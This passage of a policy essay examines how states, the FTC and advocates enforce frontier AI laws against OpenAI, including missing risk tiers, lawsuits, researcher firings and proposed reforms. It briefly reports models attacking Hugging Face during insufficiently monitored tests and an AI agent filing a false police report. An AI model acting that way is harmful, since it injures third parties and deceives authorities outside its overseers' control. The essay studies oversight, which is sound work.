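OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier requires particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying safety reports gave a tier in any category.

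OpenAI says it is "confident" it complies with SB 53. It did publish assessments of these models, but under the older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

This defence works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk under the Preparedness Framework, so readers of the safety report learned how dangerous the company thought the model was. They had no equivalent rating for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess. OpenAI might reply that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. However, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework when it releases a new model. If the tiers exist, OpenAI would need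 to explain why the reports omit them. If they don't, OpenAI did not follow its framework.

Judging by the public record, this kind of breach should be the easiest to prove. The promise is definite and both documents are on OpenAI's website, so the state would not need an expert on frontier models. The penalty would be small, however, at most $3 million for three releases, or $12 million if a court counted each missing category separately.

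The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI read the Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards only for a model that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and the Midas Project disagreed. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December the office had announced no case under SB 53 over either accusation.

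Bonta may still be looking into them, and he could ask the court for permission to add an SB 53 claim to his suit. A watchdog with no power to sue has compared OpenAI's promises with its reports, as the law's publication rules allow anyone to do. So far, no official has publicly acted on the result.

### The other suits and the federal inquiry

California was the tenth state to sue OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued first, on 1 June, over ChatGPT's effects on users, especially minors. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida brought ten claims, including negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant and wants to hold him personally liable, which gives him a reason to care about the result that a fine on the company would not.

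On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately with the help of the same lawyers. Sharing lawyers lets small states spread the cost of a case as a repeat player would, while the separate filings force OpenAI to defend itself in eight courts. Among other things, the states accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and encourages delusions.

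Seven of those eight attorneys general are Republicans, as is Florida's, although a Republican White House has opposed state regulation of AI. Earlier contacts did not protect OpenAI in California either. In September 2025 Bonta was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He later reached an agreement with the company over its restructuring as a for-profit business, and a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project's California branch has urged him to revisit the agreement. OpenAI's size and connections did not prevent ten states from suing. The research on banks and brokers suggests that large firms gain most before officials decide to sue.

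None of the ten suits is based on a frontier AI law. Nine concern injuries to ChatGPT users, whose families can tell a jury what happened, and in California's the victim is Hugging Face. A missing risk tier has no victim, which may explain why the Midas Project's allegations have led to no similar suit. The pattern suggests that states will sue much more readily after visible harm than over breaches of the duties meant to prevent it.

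The federal government is also using an old law. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

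This inquiry partly answers OpenAI's complaint that it is being singled out. But if the FTC finds a violation, a first case would probably end in an order without a fine, as with Facebook in 2012, whereas California can seek penalties immediately.

Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and three other nonprofits prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents involving more than one developer, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. One of the nonprofits' lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was until recently New Jersey's attorney general.

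SB 53 gives these groups no right to sue, so they have to use the older law. Private plaintiffs cannot collect its $2,500 penalties, and they must show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by accepting that staff time spent responding to a practice can count as such a loss. Even so, four nonprofits will have to match the legal budgets of five of the world's richest technology companies, whereas Bonta can draw on a state department.

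### What the court will have to decide

OpenAI has 30 days from receiving the complaint to respond in court, so its first filing was not due before mid-December. It will probably begin by asking the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims. The judge would then have to decide whether a law about business practices covers experiments that a company runs on models it has not yet sold. The European Commission's inquiry raises the same question, but the EU's AI Act has an explicit exemption for research and California's Unfair Competition Law does not.

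If the claims survive, the state will have to prove which statements misled the public and what monitoring OpenAI had in July. The nuisance claim also requires proof that the danger continues, and OpenAI says it has since built more isolated test environments and added monitoring. The better those measures work, the weaker the case for a court order, though penalties for past conduct would remain possible.

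Winning an injunction could give California lasting leverage over OpenAI. Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law faces a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. One continuing violation could cost OpenAI up to about $2.2 million a year, which is too little to deter it by itself. But the state would need to prove only that the company had intentionally disobeyed a specific order.

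OpenAI and Bonta may both prefer to settle. A settlement could bring outside checks on testing, or quick reports to the state, within months, and it would avoid the risk that a judge rejects the nuisance theory. But it would leave open how to count violations and whether the law covers internal testing, and rulings on those questions would matter most to other developers. Bonta could also give up claims that nobody has tested, as the FTC did with Facebook. He does not yet know what most of the 80 incidents were, so a broad release of claims would be risky for him.

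A full trial would be slow. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the case ended only in 2023, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. The models that attacked Hugging Face will have been replaced many times before a case that long ends. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial if the state is likely to win and the danger is serious enough. Both sides would then have to give the judge evidence about OpenAI's current safeguards while the company is still using them.

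## Reforms that offset unequal resources

California sued OpenAI over an attack that the victim had announced. When no victim announces a breach, the state will have to find it, prove it and sustain a lawsuit against a richer defendant.

Galanter ended his 1974 article by asking what could narrow the gap between experienced parties and everyone else. Reformers can change the rules, the courts and agencies that apply them, or the supply of legal services. They can also change the parties, by organising people with small separate claims into a group that can plan for the long run. His later article *Delivering Legality* uses the same four levels of reform.

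Galanter expected little from new rules on their own, because parties who already have lawyers are best placed to use them. California and Vermont gave car buyers similar rights, but buyers won more often in Vermont, where the state ran the hearings. Galanter thought that organising the weaker parties was the reform most likely to lead to the others, since an organised group can lobby for rules and pay for lawyers. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (Epp, 1999) points out that Galanter's article therefore explains how weaker parties could improve their position as well as why they lose.

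Advocacy groups have started to organise in this way over AI. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. Unlike the buyer of one faulty car, such groups can lobby on every bill. But they cannot sue under the state frontier AI laws, so for now organising helps them more with lobbying than with enforcement.

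### Fees that pay for the regulator

New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them. This protects the regulator from budget cuts like those that weakened the IRS and narrows the gap in resources. If eight developers had split the $2 million a year that California's Department of Justice expected to need for incident reports, each would have paid $250,000 a year. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about four minutes.

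The EU charges the largest online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide yearly profit. Meta and TikTok challenged the fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put its formula in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct this. Meta had also complained that platforms that make a loss pay nothing, which leaves the profitable ones to pay more. A fee tied to profit would have the same problem in frontier AI, where some developers have run large losses.

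A regulator can also become dependent on the companies that pay it. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, provided 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, between 2003 and 2008. Banks could switch regulators by changing their legal form, so the office had a reason to keep its largest payer happy. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified serious problems at the bank for years but had done little about them before it failed in 2008.

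Frontier developers cannot easily choose another regulator, because New York's law applies to any that offer their models in the state, wherever they are based. But with so few developers paying the fee, a legislature should set it by formula so that none of them can bargain over it. Fees reliably pay for staff, but there is little direct evidence that they make enforcement tougher.

### Awards and protection for whistleblowers

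Agencies can also pay for information. When someone's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Awards weaken one of a large company's main advantages, its control over what outsiders know.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. In health care, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and a federal law lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the proceeds. The industry differs in other ways, such as closer regulation,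 so this reward may not explain the whole gap.

The same study shows why employees stay silent. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% alleged that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties. In later work, the three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected.

No state frontier AI law offers whistleblower awards, and copying the SEC's terms into California's SB 53 would achieve little because the penalties are too small. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, and the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Even without that threshold, the award could be at most $300,000, which is probably less than a year's pay for many of the researchers who would know about a breach and would risk their careers by reporting it. On a European fine of $900 million, the same terms would produce an award of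 $90 million to $270 million.

Awards also attract weak tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A frontier AI programme would be much smaller, but its staff would need enough technical knowledge to pick out the serious reports.

Protection against retaliation is more common than awards. The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois include it, and the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would also ban retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 53 strongly protects employees whose reports qualify. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

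### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The first prominent test of that protection came within a year. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

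According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs. The company also had reasons to worry about security, since an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room had been arrested before the dismissals.

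The researchers deny leaking anything. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), each describes a different reason for dismissal. Balesni was told in an exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood, the two organisations that OpenAI let examine its records of the attack. He says the company told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, which she could still access because the IT department had failed to remove access she once needed for work. All three warned that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

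OpenAI answered that it agreed with their recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and shared an internal memo that read "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a genuine rule about sensitive information and enforce it most strictly against people who talk to evaluators. To judge how far each account is true, an outsider would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule.

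SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is right. It probably covers all three, since they worked on safety. But it protects only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. METR is none of these, although OpenAI had invited it in. An award programme would not have helped, since awards go to people who report to an enforcer. Legislators could extend protection to reports made to approved outside evaluators, and require those evaluators to keep the reports confidential to meet the company's legitimate concern about secrets.

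On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking it to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, the warning reached the executives but went no further. The House members set a deadline of 13 November but could not compel an answer. Once Democrats take control of the House in January, their committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

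### Inspectors inside the company

A regulator that stations its own staff at a company depends less on employees taking such risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. They can go anywhere on the site and question anyone without notice. The NRC moves them after at most seven years so they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

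Inspectors who work at a plant can still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The damage had built up over years while inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to save the owner money.

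The best statistical evidence comes from banks. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank may get more attention than one of the same size in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares such banks. Those that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study measures supervision in general, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from having examiners on the premises.

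Examiners who work inside a bank may come to see things as the bank does. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her suit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says that the bill would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. Unlike auditors in Illinois, the evaluators would not need the developer to hire them again. Assigning two evaluators to each of a dozen companies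 would take only 24 people. Capture may be a greater danger than at a power plant, though, because an expert on frontier models who leaves the government has few other employers. Rotating evaluators would help, as would barring them from jobs at the companies they inspected for a year or two, though the ban would make recruitment harder.

Voluntary access is already growing. NPR reports that Sam Altman promised in September to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. But a company can narrow access it granted voluntarily. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, which OpenAI denies.

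### Approval before release

Under SB 53, a developer can release a model immediately, and the state has to prove afterwards that the company broke a promise. Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes delay expensive for it. If a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue lost 5% of its revenue while it waited, each week would cost it about $29 million, 29 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

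Senator Adam Schiff proposed such a system in the MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Private verification organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that failed the government's standards. The revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress has not passed any of the three bills.

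Medicines are the best-known case of prior approval. In 1960 a manufacturer asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the company had to wait. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries but few in the United States. If the FDA had carried the burden of proof, it would probably have lacked the evidence to stop the sale.

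Approval also causes harms that are harder to measure, such as patients going without a useful drug during the review. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees for faster reviews, and the industry renegotiates the review deadlines with the FDA every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. AI developers paying for a licensing office would have the same reason to press for deadlines.

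A drug trial can measure whether patients improve, but there is no accepted test of whether a frontier model is safe. Without one, an agency might approve nearly everything or delay models for reasons it cannot explain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

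Private assessment can weaken regulatory approval, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the aircraft after delegating much of the technical checking to Boeing employees, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The verification organisations in the MONITOR Act would be separate from the developers, which is an improvement, but their independence would still depend on who chose and paid them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that an agency should choose and pay them.

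Developers are also drafting rules. In October *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That is a critic's reading, but a developer that writes the first draft of a statute is directly playing for rules.

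Replacing state laws with a milder federal one would also weaken enforcement. The Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

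### Private rights to sue

A legislature that does not trust an attorney general to act can let the people affected sue. In 2008 Illinois passed a law on biometric data, such as scans of faces and fingerprints, that lets individuals claim $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The state's supreme court later ruled that they need not show any harm beyond the violation. Texas passed a similar law in 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

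Facebook users sued the company under the Illinois law in 2015 over its face-recognition feature and settled for $650 million. Texas first used its own law in 2022, against the same company, and settled for $1.4 billion two years later. The amounts are weak evidence of who litigates better, because the states differ in size and the Texas penalties were higher. But the dates suggest that a law may go unused for a long time when only one enforcer can bring cases.

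The lawyers in such cases are often specialists who bring many similar claims, so they give one-shotters some of a repeat player's experience. These lawyers also look for easy targets. Thousands of suits under the Illinois law were against employers who used fingerprint scanners to record working hours. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan counted as a violation, and the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The following year, the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

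Harm from frontier AI rarely has such a clear set of victims, and many customers accept terms of service that require private arbitration. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would be more useful to a company such as Hugging Face, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences, but notes that the hard part is turning the principle into a workable standard. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, whereas the state laws try to prevent it.

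### Stronger settlements

An attorney general can improve a settlement without new legislation by insisting that the company admit the facts. Other states and injured parties could then use the admission, which is why companies refuse to make one. The SEC began demanding admissions in some cases in 2013 but still settles most cases without them. Demanding an admission could turn a quick settlement into a trial, so it is probably worth doing only where the state has strong evidence.

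A judge can also review the terms of a settlement. In the Illinois Facebook case, the parties first agreed on $550 million, then added $100 million after Judge James Donato questioned whether that was enough. Judges have less room when an agency is the plaintiff. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the SEC and Citigroup because nobody had established the facts, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that he could not require an admission.

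Who monitors compliance also matters. In January 2021 the US Justice Department settled a criminal case against Boeing over the 737 MAX and let the company report on its own compliance. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft in flight. The department later concluded that Boeing had failed to run the compliance programme it had promised. Boeing's own reports did not prevent the breach, though an outside monitor might have missed the problems too.

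The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook takes a middle course by letting the company select the assessor, subject to the agency's approval. A state settling with a frontier developer could go further and choose the monitor itself, at the developer's expense. The state should also reserve a clear power to change the settlement's terms, and should release only claims based on facts it already knows. The state gives up little by including these terms if the developer agrees to them, and how hard the developer resists each one may be a clue to what the state has not yet found.

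### Political misuse and smaller firms

Stronger enforcers can also do more harm. An official who can block a release could use that power to reward friends, punish critics or extract promises that have nothing to do with safety. The Federal Communications Commission had similar leverage over the sale of the media company Paramount, which needed its approval. It approved the sale in July 2025 after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS News. The commission's chairman said this would help restore trust in the news, while a dissenting commissioner called it government control over editorial decisions.

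The new federal bills would all put their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Making the regulator an independent agency would offer only partial protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, who had both taken part in the agency's long dispute with Facebook. Published standards, written reasons and quick appeals would limit abuse better, but appeals also give the richer party back some of the advantage it gains from delay. Private suits and state enforcement spread enforcement power among people a president cannot dismiss.

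Smaller firms may also suffer, since compliance is a heavier burden for a company with ten lawyers than for one with a thousand. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors soon after the EU's privacy regulation took effect, and that the market for those vendors became more concentrated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar fear among officials in Washington that overregulation will slow AI development.

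Thresholds can offset much of the inequality in resources. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act set duties according to a developer's size, and the state laws set a revenue threshold. But *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a blog post on the June federal draft, points out that a company with enormous funding but no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would escape the audits. Counting spending on computing power alongside revenue would catch such a company and still exempt a small start-up.

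### Which reforms have the best evidence

The table ranks the reforms by the strength of the evidence that they change how companies or their checkers behave, starting with the strongest.

| Reform | Best evidence | Status for frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and central payment of auditors, with repeat checks | Randomised trial in Gujarat | Untried |
| Inspectors inside the company | Comparison of similar banks under more and less supervision; failures at Davis-Besse | Proposed in the SAFE AI Act |
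| Whistleblower awards | More employee detection in health care, where awards exist | Untried |
| Whistleblower protection | Frequent retaliation shows the need; little proof that the laws prevent it | Law in California and Illinois |
| Private rights to sue | Earlier action in Illinois than in Texas over face recognition | Absent from the state frontier laws; liability to third parties proposed in the SAFE AI Act |
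| Approval before release | Thalidomide; the 737 MAX as a warning | Proposed in the MONITOR Act |
| Fees on developers | Secure funding, but Washington Mutual shows the risk of dependence | Law in New York and Illinois |
| Admissions, court review and agency-chosen monitors | Individual cases | Available in any settlement; untried |

The reforms with the best evidence may not have the largest effect. Approval before release has few clean tests, because a country normally requires it for every drug or aircraft at once, which leaves no comparison group. It might still change a developer's conduct more than any other reform here, since the company could not earn anything from a model until the regulator approved it. The evidence for whistleblower awards is better, but with penalties as low as California's, the awards would hardly be large enough to persuade anyone to come forward.
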